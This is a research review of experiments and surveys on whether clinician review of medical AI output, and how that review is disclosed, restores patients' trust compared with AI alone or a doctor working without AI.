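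The labels without verification didn't mention whether anyone checked the results, so the comparison is between a promise of review and no information about review. Participants may have assumed that a doctor would check the results anyway, because they had read in the instructions that their own provider had recommended the device, and every label included advice to talk to a doctor after an alert. A label that explicitly ruled out any check might have done worse, in which case 15.5 points understates the difference between reviewed AI and AI alone. The comparison is still the relevant one for a hospital that already reviews its AI's output and is deciding whether to tell patients.

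In a second experiment, the same participants rated four labels one at a time. This is closer to real life, where a doctor usually offers a patient one device instead of a choice of two. The promise of verification now had no statistically detectable effect on whether people would trust the device's results (odds ratio 1.21, interval 0.94 to 1.55, where 1 means no effect). But it made people more likely to say they would use the device (odds ratio 1.47, interval 1.12 to 1.94).

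The analysis may partly explain the lack of a clear effect on trust. Zhu and colleagues adjusted the trust results for how credible participants found the label, but the promise of verification had made the label more credible (odds ratio 1.60). If participants trusted the device more because they found the label more credible, the adjustment would remove that part of the effect. The unadjusted effect on trust was probably larger, though perhaps still smaller than in the side-by-side comparison, which drew attention to every difference between the labels.

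Promising verification also lowered the odds that participants would seek a second opinion by about a quarter. Participants said they would seek one in 63% of all ratings, but the drop is evidence that a careless review could leave some patients without the second opinion that would have caught a mistake. Zhu and colleagues warn that trust in a provider can lead patients to expect too much of the AI and rely on it too heavily.

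The promise had the largest effect on older patients, raising the probability of preferring a device for use by 30 points among people aged 55 or over, compared with 14 points among those aged 18 to 34. In the Pew survey, adults under 30 were the least comfortable with their doctors using AI, so the people most uneasy about medical AI may not be those whom review reassures most. The promise also had a larger effect on people who knew little or a moderate amount about AI (25 points) than on those who knew a lot (10 points). These comparisons are less reliable than the overall results because only 92 participants were 55 or over and the researchers tested many subgroups. The sample was also unusually well educated, with 78% holding at least a bachelor's degree.

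### Accuracy first in Germany, the doctor first in Denmark

*Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which accuracy mattered much more than the doctor's role. The researchers asked 3,030 people in Germany to read about a city hospital that uses AI to ease its doctors' workload. In some descriptions, doctors worked with the AI, made the decisions and told the patients, while in others the AI made the decisions and told the patients itself. The researchers also varied the AI's cost, whether it made more or fewer wrong decisions than doctors, and whether it was monitored and doctors could trace how it worked.

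Participants rated their support for the AI on a 7-point scale. When the AI was used for diagnosis, letting it decide independently lowered support by 0.41 points. Support was 0.78 points lower for an AI that was wrong more often than doctors, and 0.70 points higher for one that was wrong less often, compared with an AI that was wrong equally often. Accuracy explained up to 10.5% of the variation in participants' answers, while the doctor's role explained at most 1.3%.

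An earlier Danish survey gave nearly the opposite result. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 adults to choose repeatedly between three AI systems for a hospital, or reject all three. Whether the physician or the system was responsible for the final decision accounted for 46.8% of the total weight in people's choices. The AI's accuracy accounted for 6.6%, less than how well its decisions could be explained (27.3%) and whether it had been tested for discrimination (14.8%).

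The next table compares the clinician's effect with the effects of accuracy in three studies. The units differ between rows, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Study setting | What the clinician does | Effect of the clinician | AI improves from worse than a doctor to equal | AI improves from equal to better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, a rash | Is present | 18.4 percentage points | 19.1 | 13.4 |
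| Germany, hospital diagnosis | Decides and tells the patient | 0.41 scale points | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Denmark, hospital AI | Is responsible for the decision | 3.80 utility units | not offered | 0.59 |

Part of the disagreement arises because Ploug and colleagues offered no AI that performed worse than a physician. They assumed that no hospital would knowingly introduce one. Participants could never reject a dangerous system, so accuracy could have little effect on their choices. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including a worse AI would probably have changed the weights.

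The American rash experiment shows how large this effect can be. The Danish survey calculated each feature's weight by dividing the gap between its best and worst options by the sum of all the features' gaps. The same calculation for the rash experiment gives accuracy a weight of about 35% and the clinician 20%. Without the option of an AI worse than a general practitioner, accuracy would fall to 18% and the clinician would rise to 25%, moving from second place to first even though nobody's preferences had changed.

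Even so, the range of accuracy offered can't fully explain the results. For the German participants, having an AI that was better than doctors instead of equally good mattered more than having doctors make the decisions. The Danish participants gave the physician's responsibility more than six times the weight of a similar improvement in accuracy.

The wording of the doctor's role probably explains much of the remaining difference. The Danish survey asked who was responsible, and participants may have thought that if the system was responsible, nobody would answer for a mistake, since patients can complain about or sue a physician but not software. The German descriptions put the AI in charge of decisions but left the hospital responsible for them. A physician can also be legally responsible for a decision she signed without reading, so responsibility doesn't guarantee clinician review. Ploug's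 Danish participants may therefore have cared more about having someone to blame for mistakes than about having a clinician check the AI's decisions.

The German study also split human oversight across two features, the doctor's role and the AI's transparency. Kühne and colleagues defined transparency to include both whether doctors could trace how the AI worked and whether it was monitored. Support fell by 0.86 points when the AI was neither traceable nor monitored, about twice as much as when it decided independently. That drop probably partly reflects the missing oversight, but the design can't separate this from dislike of a system that doctors don't understand. The effect of the doctor's role alone therefore understates how much the German participants cared about human control.

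The studies also use different statistics, which widens the apparent gap between them. Explained variance depends on the square of an effect, so small effects look even smaller. In Germany, having an AI make fewer errors than doctors, rather than more, raised support 3.6 times as much as having doctors make the decisions. Yet accuracy explained about eight times as much of the variance. By the same calculation, a clinician's presence would explain only about 3% of the variance in the American choices, and accuracy about 6%. Comparing the 1.3% of variance that doctors explain in Germany with their 18-point effect in the United States would therefore exaggerate the difference between the two countries.

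The type of question also differed. The Danish participants compared three systems and could choose one or reject them all, so they had to decide what mattered most. The German participants rated one description at a time, so someone who disliked medical AI in general could give every version a low score. Such differences between people add to the variance that the systems' features don't explain.

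National attitudes seem a less likely explanation. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, gave an adapted version of the Danish survey to 596 people in Singapore. Responsibility again came first, with 31.5% of the weight, and accuracy received only about 9%. Similar rankings in two very different countries suggest that the questionnaire shaped the result at least as much as the population did. But two of the Danish researchers also worked on the Singapore study, and it too offered no AI that was worse than a doctor, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

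The samples may still have influenced the results. Kühne and colleagues used a panel drawn at random from the German population that oversampled immigrants and their children, while the Danish survey used a commercial consumer panel. In Germany, people who rated their own health as worse than average objected less to an AI that decided independently, so surveys of the general public may overstate how much patients value the doctor's role.

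### Small differences between diagnosis and treatment

The task made little difference in these studies. Kühne and colleagues found that a doctor's role had similar effects on support for AI in diagnosis and in treatment. In the Danish survey, whether AI was used for diagnosis or treatment planning received 3% of the total weight. Disease severity received 1.5% in that survey and about 11% in Singapore.

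Pew's poll found much larger differences between tasks than the experiments did, partly because its list went beyond medical decisions to scheduling and insurance. But the experiments also told participants how accurate the AI was, and Pew did not. People who know only that an AI will make a diagnosis have to guess how often it will be wrong, and may judge by how hard the task seems. So some of the differences between tasks in polls may reflect assumptions about the AI's accuracy, and might shrink if people knew how accurate it was.

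## Experiments comparing reviewed AI with a doctor working without AI

Experiments that compare reviewed AI with a doctor working without AI have had mixed results on whether review restores patients' confidence. In some, people trusted a doctor who used AI as much as one who didn't, or slightly more. In others, trust fell as soon as people learned that the doctor used AI, and in one experiment, having a doctor revise a chatbot's advice restored almost none of the lost trust.

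### An eye clinic with and without AI

The most detailed comparison comes from Germany. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, reported in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In the first, 489 people imagined four visits to an eye doctor: a screening for eye damage from diabetes, an emergency with a detached retina, a prediction of health risks from images of the retina, and a follow-up for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

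The doctor decided on the diagnosis and the advice in every version. One group of participants read that she examined the images without AI, a second that AI highlighted features in the images for her, and a third that the AI also suggested a preliminary diagnosis, which she reviewed. Each participant saw the same arrangement in all four visits, so nobody compared arrangements.

On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 when AI highlighted features and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. The small rise for highlighting could easily be due to chance, but the fall for suggested diagnoses was statistically significant. Participants' opinion of the doctor fell slightly more, from 5.33 without AI to 4.93 when AI suggested a diagnosis. They also felt more strongly that she would overlook their individual circumstances.

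Many participants said they feared doctors would rely too heavily on the AI. One imagined a stressed doctor passing on a recommendation that might be wrong, just to get through the work. Others proposed that the doctor state or record her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In one participant's words, she should "not be primed by the AI's suggestion".

### When the doctor looks first

Schaffernak and colleagues tested this remedy in their second experiment, with 570 people. Some versions described concurrent review and others described sequential review, in which the doctor gave her own assessment before she saw the AI's output. The table shows the average ratings from both experiments.

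| What participants read | Trust in the decisions | Trustworthiness of the provider | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| No AI | 5.28 | 5.33 | 5.55 |
| AI highlights features | 5.37 | 5.40 | 5.62 |
| AI suggests a diagnosis | 5.00 | 4.93 | 5.42 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.28 | 5.54 |
| AI highlights features, concurrent review | 5.51 | 5.51 | 5.89 |
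| AI highlights features, sequential review | 5.54 | 5.51 | 5.84 |
| AI suggests a diagnosis, concurrent review | 4.87 | 4.86 | 5.38 |
| AI suggests a diagnosis, sequential review | 5.35 | 5.36 | 5.67 |

Under concurrent review, people trusted the decisions 0.64 points less when the AI suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features. Under sequential review, the difference shrank to 0.19 points, which could be due to chance. When the AI only highlighted features, review order barely affected trust, presumably because there was no suggested diagnosis to sway the doctor.

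With a suggested diagnosis and sequential review, trust was 0.18 points higher than for the doctor without AI. A rough 95% interval for this difference, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from −0.04 to 0.40. Any true loss of trust is probably tiny, and this form of review earns as much trust as a doctor working alone. Concurrent review of a suggested diagnosis earned less trust, scoring about 0.3 points below the doctor without AI in both experiments.

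AI that highlighted features scored significantly higher than no AI in the second experiment, by 0.34 and 0.37 points, but by only 0.09 in the first. Some of the larger advantage may come from how the researchers selected participants. They removed people who misremembered how the doctor had used AI. In the AI groups, they also removed people who misremembered whether she had given her own assessment first. This second check removed about a fifth of those still in the AI groups, so the people who remained may have read more attentively than those in the group without AI. But the results stayed largely the same when the researchers included everyone who had failed these checks.

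The doctor in the sequential versions also told the patient her opinion before consulting the AI. One participant said the AI was not unsettling "only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand". A radiologist who reads every scan without AI first might gain no trust if patients never hear about it. The stories also didn't say whether the AI agreed with the doctor. Patients who hear both opinions will sometimes hear them conflict, and the experiment can't show how that affects trust.

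Sequential review may also protect the doctor if something goes wrong. Schaffernak and colleagues cite an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2026) in which members of the public judged an invented malpractice case against a doctor who had disagreed with a correct AI. They judged her more harshly if she had read the CT scan only once, after seeing the AI's output, than if she had first read it without AI. But sequential review takes more time, and hospitals often buy these systems to work faster. Some clinicians may also see a fixed order as a threat to their autonomy. Patients' ratings can't show whether the order also makes clinicians more accurate.

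Willingness to follow the advice varied less than trust. It didn't differ significantly between the groups in the first experiment. In the second, people were less willing to follow the advice after concurrent review of a suggested diagnosis than when the AI only highlighted features, but none of the four AI groups differed significantly from the group without AI. Every story ended with a worrying result and advice to act on it, and people may follow such advice to be safe even if they doubt how the doctor reached it. People might respond differently to an all-clear, because accepting a mistaken one leaves a disease untreated.

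Most participants were employees studying part-time at German universities. About 70% were women and the average age was 25, but two of the four stories were about visits for diseases more common in older people. The effects of AI were similar across the stories, although participants trusted the doctor somewhat less in the glaucoma story, whether or not she used AI.

### A chatbot's advice, revised by a doctor

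The eye clinic experiments can't show how much review closes the gap between AI alone and an unaided doctor, because a doctor made the decision in every version. The online advice experiments by Reis and colleagues can, because they included all three conditions. In the first of their two studies, 1,050 people read four exchanges between a patient and a digital health service, about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, acid reflux and agoraphobia. A label credited the answers to a physician, AI or both.

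The answers were identical under every label. ChatGPT drafted them, and a physician then edited them, added information and checked them for accuracy. All participants therefore rated AI answers that a physician had reviewed, including those who believed a physician had written them without AI.

People rated advice with the physician's label as more reliable than advice with the AI label, by 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual ratings vary). They also rated it as more reliable than advice credited to both, by 0.29. The gaps for empathy were 0.27 and 0.26. Because the gaps are all measured from the physician's score, the share that review closed follows directly:

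reliability: (0.28 − 0.29) / 0.28 ≈ −4%

empathy: (0.27 − 0.26) / 0.27 ≈ 4%

The best estimate is thus that adding a physician to the label restored none of the loss. With 350 people per label, this estimate is imprecise, and a rough calculation suggests that the physician label could have restored up to about half of the loss. It is very unlikely to have restored all of it. The second study, with 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, produced the same pattern. In both studies, the labels had no detectable effect on how easy people found the advice to understand, so participants weren't simply rating advice lower on every measure when the label mentioned AI.

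The second study described clinician review quite precisely. Participants in the combined group read that the source was an AI-supported chatbot whose answers a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented. They also read about a platform on which a doctor reviewed every response and could revise it "if necessary". That phrase may have suggested that the doctor often changed nothing. Participants judged other people's exchanges and couldn't ask questions of their own, so the results may not apply to a patient who knows the reviewing doctor.

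Other research suggests that review can narrow the gap. A 2024 study by Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter, cited by Schaffernak and colleagues, found some evidence that trust was highest for decisions by a physician alone, lower for a physician with AI, and lowest for AI alone.

### Doctors who are known to use AI

Patients may learn that a doctor uses AI before they receive any advice, for instance from an advertisement or a clinic's website. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, by the researchers who ran the online advice experiments, reports an experiment in which 1,276 American adults saw an invented advertisement for a family doctor. One version didn't mention AI, while the others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment.

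The average trustworthiness rating was 3.88 out of 5 when the advertisement didn't mention AI, and between 3.61 and 3.66 when it did. Willingness to make an appointment fell further, from 3.61 with no mention of AI to 3.32 for administrative AI, 3.16 for diagnostic AI and 3.15 for AI used in treatment. The differences between the three uses of AI could be due to chance. The advertisements didn't explain how the doctor would use the AI or whether she would check its output.

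Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, found a much larger loss. They asked 1,762 American adults to imagine having moderate symptoms and considering a visit to "Doctor M", a doctor of average experience. Participants' intention to seek the doctor's help, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, depended heavily on one sentence about AI.

| What participants read about Doctor M | Intention to seek help |
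|---|---|
| Does not use AI at all | 0.63 |
| No mention of AI | 0.50 |
| Uses AI to a moderate extent | 0.34 |
| Uses AI extensively | 0.30 |

The size of the loss depends on how the doctor working without AI is described. Moderate use of AI lowered the intention to seek help by 0.16 compared with a doctor described without any mention of AI, but by 0.29 compared with one who explicitly avoided it. The explicit statement fits the definition of an unaided clinician better, since some participants who read nothing about AI may have assumed that the doctor used it. Experiments that leave AI out of the description, as the advertisement experiment did, may therefore understate how much patients prefer a doctor who doesn't use it. But a promise to avoid AI could also raise interest above what an ordinary doctor would get.

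Chen and Cui's descriptions named ChatGPT as an example of the AI that Doctor M used to evaluate symptoms and decide on treatments. That probably made participants picture a doctor typing symptoms into a consumer chatbot, which is very different from a radiologist checking marks on a scan. No group read about a specialised medical system, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from naming ChatGPT.

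*The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* (Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues, 2024) is often counted among the studies that found no loss of patient confidence. The experiment surveyed 398 current and former patients of a hospital in Utrecht in April 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Some imagined being the parent of a newborn in intensive care with a possible blood infection, and others imagined having rheumatoid arthritis. A physician recommended treatment with or without support from an AI system.

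Trust in the arthritis case was almost identical with and without AI. In the newborn case, the median rating of the physician's competence was 5.6 out of 7 with AI and 5.8 without, and the median rating of her integrity was 6.0 with AI and 6.3 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. With only about 90 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a loss as large as the one in the online advice experiment. Women rated the physician's competence and integrity significantly lower when she used AI in the newborn case, while men didn't, but the researchers also checked several other characteristics, so a difference on one of them could have arisen by chance. The newborn result is better read as inconclusive than as evidence that using AI doesn't reduce trust in the doctor.

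### Messages that AI drafts for doctors

Many clinics now use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages, which a clinician then edits and sends. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) tested how patients react to such replies. The 1,455 respondents, nearly all current or former patients of Duke University Health System in North Carolina, read replies to a refill request, a question about a side effect and a question about a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians wrote some of the replies and AI wrote the others. The researchers separately varied whether each reply had a label naming a human author, a label naming AI, or no label.

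Respondents preferred the AI's replies, which tended to be longer and more detailed. They rated their satisfaction with these replies 0.30 points higher on a 5-point scale, and their sense of being cared for 0.43 points higher. But an AI label lowered satisfaction regardless of who had written the reply, by 0.13 points compared with a human label and 0.09 points compared with no label.

The label's effect didn't detectably depend on who actually wrote the reply, so the effects of the label and of authorship can be added. An AI reply labeled as AI would score about 0.21 points higher (0.30 minus 0.09) than a physician's reply with no label. A clinic that switched to AI drafts and disclosed it could therefore end up with more satisfied patients, even though disclosure lowered satisfaction. The study's physicians had checked the AI replies and made minimal changes, so the text was reviewed AI,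 but it was labeled as written by AI. Satisfaction with a message is also a weaker test than trust in a diagnosis, because a patient can be pleased with a long, friendly reply that is wrong.

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) found the same combination in a survey of 142 people reading health information. Participants trusted text from a language model more than text from human professionals, but trusted either kind more when it was labelled as human-written. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* reports that Rubin and colleagues found a similar effect across nine studies of emotional support with 6,282 participants. People perceived identical AI replies as more empathic when they believed a human had sent them.

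Cavalier and colleagues also asked respondents to rank five ways of disclosing the AI's involvement. The most popular, which a third of those who answered ranked first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". This wording doesn't mention AI and names the doctor as the author. It would be misleading if AI wrote the draft and the doctor only signed off on it, but more accurate if the doctor rewrote the draft substantially. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used AI drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending.

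### Why some studies find a loss and others don't

To compare the studies, the next table shows each change as a percentage of the rating scale's range. For example, a fall of 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is 5% of the six-point range. The comparison is rough because the studies measured different outcomes.

| Setting | What participants learned | Outcome | Change from a doctor without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
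| Eye clinic, Germany | AI highlights features | Trust in the decisions | +1.5% (not significant) to +6% |
| Eye clinic, Germany | AI suggests a diagnosis, sequential review | Trust in the decisions | +3% (not significant) |
| Eye clinic, Germany | AI suggests a diagnosis, concurrent review | Trust in the decisions | −5% |
| Newborn intensive care, Netherlands | AI supports the physician's decision | Physician's competence | −3% (not significant) |
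| Patient messages, United States | AI wrote the message | Satisfaction | −2% compared with no label |
| Doctor's advertisement, United States | Doctor uses AI for diagnosis | Trustworthiness | −6.5% |
| Doctor's advertisement, United States | Doctor uses AI for diagnosis | Willingness to make an appointment | −11% |
| Doctor M, United States | Doctor uses AI such as ChatGPT to a moderate extent | Intention to seek help | −16% compared with no mention of AI, −29% compared with stated non-use |

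The AI's role explains part of the pattern. In the eye clinic, people accepted AI that highlighted features but were wary of AI that suggested a diagnosis. But in the advertisement experiment, AI for administration lowered trust nearly as much as AI for diagnosis. In the Duke experiment, the effect of the AI label didn't detectably depend on whether the message was about a refill or a possible cancer. People may distinguish between roles only when a description lets them picture what the doctor and the AI each do.

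An expert's standing can improve when AI checks the expert's work, rather than the reverse. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence*, showed 166 people a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. Participants rated the technician as more expert when an AI automatically checked her work than when she worked without AI or asked the AI for help herself. If she made a mistake, they thought less of her even though the AI caught it. The technician was only producing an image for someone else to interpret, so the result may not apply to a doctor making a diagnosis. It does suggest that patients could accept AI more readily when it checks a person's work than when a person checks its answers.

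The effect of AI also varied by outcome, and the pattern differed between experiments. AI lowered willingness to book an appointment more than it lowered how trustworthy people found the doctor, but in the eye clinic it affected willingness to follow advice less than trust. One likely reason is that refusing carries different risks. A patient can easily choose another family doctor, but one who ignores advice about a detached retina could lose her sight. That would also fit the online advice experiment, in which people were less willing to follow AI-labelled advice about milder matters such as smoking or reflux, whether or not a doctor had revised it.

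People may also act differently from how they say they would. In the online advice experiment, the links people saved showed no aversion to AI. But *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* (Esmaeilzadeh, Mirzaei and Dharanikota, 2021) describes earlier research by Longoni and Bonezzi in which 26% of people signed up for a diagnosis by AI and 40% for one by a human provider. Signing up for a diagnosis is a bigger commitment than saving a link, so it is probably a better guide to what patients would do. However, that comparison didn't include AI with clinician review.

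The wording of the disclosure seems to best explain why trust differed between these studies. Trust held up when participants read about a doctor who interpreted the images herself with help from AI. It fell furthest when they read only that a doctor relied on AI to some extent. The label in the online advice experiment presented the doctor as someone who revises a chatbot's work. A doctor might do the same checking in each case. The studies also differ in country, year and participants, so comparing them can't prove that wording is the cause. The German experiment on review order provides the strongest support, because it randomly varied whether the doctor gave her own assessment first and changed little else.

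All of these experiments asked about doctors the participants didn't know, and Schaffernak and colleagues deliberately set their stories in unfamiliar clinics. People thinking about their own doctor may react differently. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025) describes focus groups on AI in heart care. Participants generally said that their opinion of their doctor wouldn't change if the doctor used AI, and some said they would think more highly of a doctor who kept up with new technology. Many had known their doctors for years and based their trust on that relationship, whatever tools the doctors used.

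## What patients already in care say about reviewed AI

Patients already in care mostly want AI and a doctor to work together, with the doctor making the decision. Very few want AI alone, which matches the national polls, but few want a doctor without AI either. It is hard to tell whether being ill changes people's answers, because none of the studies below used the same questions for patients and the general public. In most of the studies, patients were responding to hypothetical AI.

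### Hospital patients in 43 countries

The largest survey, reported in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), covers 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues collected the answers between February and November 2023, about half of them in radiology departments. In one question, they asked patients to choose how they would want a diagnosis made if an AI were about as accurate as doctors.

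| Preferred way to make the diagnosis | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 6.6% |
| AI and physicians together, physicians make the final decision | 72.9% |
| AI and physicians together with equal authority | 13.6% |
| AI and physicians together, AI makes the final decision | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

For every patient who preferred physicians alone, 11 preferred physicians who decide with AI's help. Unlike the Pew and Gallup polls, this question offered an unaided clinician as an option. But a first choice doesn't show how strong the preference is, so the result can't be used to calculate how much of the confidence gap clinician review closes. Someone who chose a joint diagnosis might trust a physician working alone almost as much.

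Busch's question also assumed that the AI was as accurate as a doctor, which removed a common reason for avoiding it. In Pew's poll, which didn't say how accurate the AI was, 41% of American adults rejected AI diagnosis even with human review. The difference between that and Busch's 6.6% is probably due more to the different questions and countries than to Busch's respondents being patients.

In the hospital sample, the sickest patients were the most negative about AI in medicine. Of those in very poor health, 56% had a negative view, compared with 7% of those in very good health. Patients in very poor health were also less likely to say they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them (26% versus 50%). Healthy people who imagine being ill may therefore overstate how readily ill people would accept AI.

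That evidence is limited because only about 200 patients reported very poor health, including 57 of the 728 in Africa but 3 of the 2,284 in North America. A few careless respondents who ticked the lowest answer throughout would be counted as both very ill and very hostile to AI. Carelessness can't easily explain the whole pattern, though, because patients in good health were also less positive than those in very good health. Busch and colleagues suggest that depression or bad experiences of care might make sicker patients more sceptical. But in Kühne and colleagues' German experiment, people in worse health objected less than healthier people did to an AI that decided independently.

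The survey probably missed many of the sickest patients because it included only people who could complete the form themselves. Hospital staff also gave it to whoever was available and willing, so the respondents don't represent all patients in the 43 countries.

### A responsible doctor and an AI that checks her

Most patients surveyed in London similarly said doctors should be responsible if AI is used for medical decisions. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, Maclean, Aniq and colleagues (2026) surveyed 162 outpatients who had come for scans between September 2023 and January 2024. Of these, 71% said doctors should be responsible and 9% said they shouldn't. Because the sample is small, the 71% has a margin of error of about 7 points.

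Maclean and colleagues interpret this as opposition to AI making decisions by itself. But the question was about responsibility, so some patients may have wanted a person to answer for mistakes, as Ploug's Danish participants perhaps did, but had no view on how closely the doctor should check the AI's output.

Most of the survey's 18 questions formed groups with correlated answers. For instance, patients who thought AI was useful also tended to think it was safe. The question about responsibility didn't belong to any group, so patients who considered AI safe probably wanted a doctor to be responsible about as often as other patients did. If so, a hospital can't expect that demand to fade as patients become more comfortable with AI.

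In the same survey, 48% of patients thought AI should be used to check doctors' judgment, while 20% thought it shouldn't. Patients who liked AI in general were more likely to support this use. The 48% shouldn't be counted as support for clinician review, in which doctors check AI. The hospital patients in Busch's study had a similar preference, with 68% positive about doctors having AI as a second opinion but only 55% positive about AI diagnosing cancer.

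It is consistent for a patient to want the doctor to be responsible for the decision and the AI to catch what the doctor missed. The AI can check the doctor's judgment only after the doctor has formed one, so this arrangement resembles the sequential review that did well in the German eye clinic experiments.

Among the London patients, 36% expected AI to make fewer errors than doctors and 29% expected it to make more. But accuracy wasn't all they cared about, as 80% would not be satisfied with an AI decision that didn't consider their feelings. A radiologist who checks the AI's reading but never speaks to the patient doesn't address that concern. The survey excluded inpatients and people having urgent scans, who might care more about speed and less about the conversation.

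### Low trust and high willingness

Men with prostate cancer who trust AI less than their doctors are still willing to listen to it. In *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, Chai, Abraham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 110 men on active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer with repeated tests instead of treating it. These men regularly have to decide whether to continue surveillance, so a question about AI advice is less abstract for them than for most people.

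The median trust rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 8 for urologists and 6 for AI in healthcare. The gap was smaller for specific tasks. Radiologists scored 8 and an AI trained to read prostate MRI scans scored 7, and the scores were the same for pathologists and an AI that analyses biopsies. At least half of the men trusted the AI no less than the specialist it was compared with. Chai and colleagues suggest that some of the difference comes from the men's relationship with their urologist, whom they see regularly, while they may never meet the person who reads their scan.

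The men then imagined that a doctor had confirmed they were eligible for both treatment and continued surveillance, and that an AI recommended one of the two. Most would consider the AI's advice and then consult a doctor or do their own research. Only 5 would reject a recommendation for treatment outright, and 4 would reject one for surveillance. None would accept a recommendation for treatment without further checking, and 3 would accept one for surveillance without it.

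Chai and colleagues conclude that patients may start using AI-assisted care before they fully trust it. This is plausible, but agreeing to consider advice is a very small commitment. In the scenario, a doctor had already approved both options, and the men could ask their own doctor before acting. A man who trusted his urologist but doubted the AI had little reason to refuse, because the urologist could still stop a bad decision.

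Trust in AI may therefore be a poor predictor of whether patients accept reviewed AI, and a better predictor of whether they would accept AI alone. The survey offers some support for this, though the numbers are tiny. Of the 8 men with very high trust in AI, 2 would fully accept its advice to continue surveillance, compared with 1 of the other 102. Most of the 12 men with low trust would still consider its advice. If few patients at a hospital refuse AI-assisted care, that doesn't show they trust the AI, since they may be relying entirely on the doctor.

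When asked about their concerns, 57% of the men chose errors and 48% chose a lack of human oversight. Fewer chose supervision when asked what would increase their trust: 38% chose limiting AI to a supporting role and 32% chose constant supervision. The most popular answer, at 55%, was proof that AI was more accurate than doctors, while 32% chose proof that it was equally accurate. These patients may expect oversight as a minimum, which would explain why more of them worried about a lack of it than said it would increase their trust.

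The men were probably unusually interested in AI and in their own disease. The researchers recruited them mainly through a co-author's newsletter for men on active surveillance, and estimate that 5.5% of subscribers responded. They didn't collect respondents' age, race or income.

Busch's hospital survey appears to show the same gap between trust and willingness, but much of it may come from the answer options. Only 44% of patients had much or very much trust in AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis, while 71% preferred to visit facilities that use AI. Busch and colleagues suggest that patients may see AI as a sign of a modern hospital, but the answer options are a simpler explanation. The trust question had a middle option, which 38% chose, and the question about facilities had none. Among the remaining patients, 70% trusted the AI, close to the 71% who preferred facilities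 that use it.

In the same survey, 43% of patients would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them, but only 7% preferred a diagnosis in which AI had the final say or worked alone. Many patients evidently would trust such an AI and still want a doctor to decide, so low demand for AI alone is weak evidence of distrust.

People may also accept AI because they expect it to help. Most of the prostate cancer patients with low trust in AI still thought it would improve outcomes. *Consumer Perspectives on Trust in and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Duong et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern from two workshops where 34 adults in Queensland, Australia, discussed four imaginary scenarios. In every scenario, participants rated AI's potential benefit higher than their trust in how it would be used.

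Responses to uncertainty also depended on the type of care. According to epocrates' summary for clinicians, *Patient trust in AI-supported care depends on context, clinician control* (2026), average trust in the long-term care scenario fell from 5.1 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 7 when participants knew less about how AI and their data would be used and which organisations were involved. In short-term care, perceived benefit rose from 5.2 to 6.0 under similar uncertainty, because participants put fast and possibly lifesaving care ahead of worries about data.

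The workshop scenarios didn't vary clinician control, so they didn't test its effect, although the summary's title suggests that the workshops found one. Participants said in discussion that they wanted the clinician to remain the main provider of care. This is useful evidence of what they valued, but it doesn't measure how much clinician control would change their trust. Duong and colleagues recruited through consumer, advocacy and community networks, so their participants weren't necessarily in care at the time.

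### Documents written by AI

One survey of patients measured everything needed to calculate how much confidence review restores, although it covered documents rather than medical decisions. In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Edwards, Entwisle and colleagues (2026) asked 1,010 people with medical conditions in the United States and Europe about clinical trial documents, such as plain-language summaries of the results. Respondents rated their trust in documents produced in three ways.

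| How the document was written | A lot of trust | Some | A little | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By AI, without human review | 12.3% | 31.1% | 32.7% | 24.0% |
| By AI, with human review | 33.4% | 41.3% | 19.4% | 5.9% |
| By humans, without AI | 39.1% | 46.5% | 10.7% | 3.7% |

Counting those with a lot of trust or some trust gives 43.4% for AI alone, 74.7% for reviewed AI and 85.6% for humans alone:

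share of the gap closed = (74.7 − 43.4) / (85.6 − 43.4) ≈ 74%

A rough calculation puts the margin of error at about 8 percentage points. Review restores most of the lost trust but not all of it, and the share depends on how much trust a person must have to be counted. It closes 79% of the gap when counting only people with a lot of trust, and 89% when counting everyone with at least a little.

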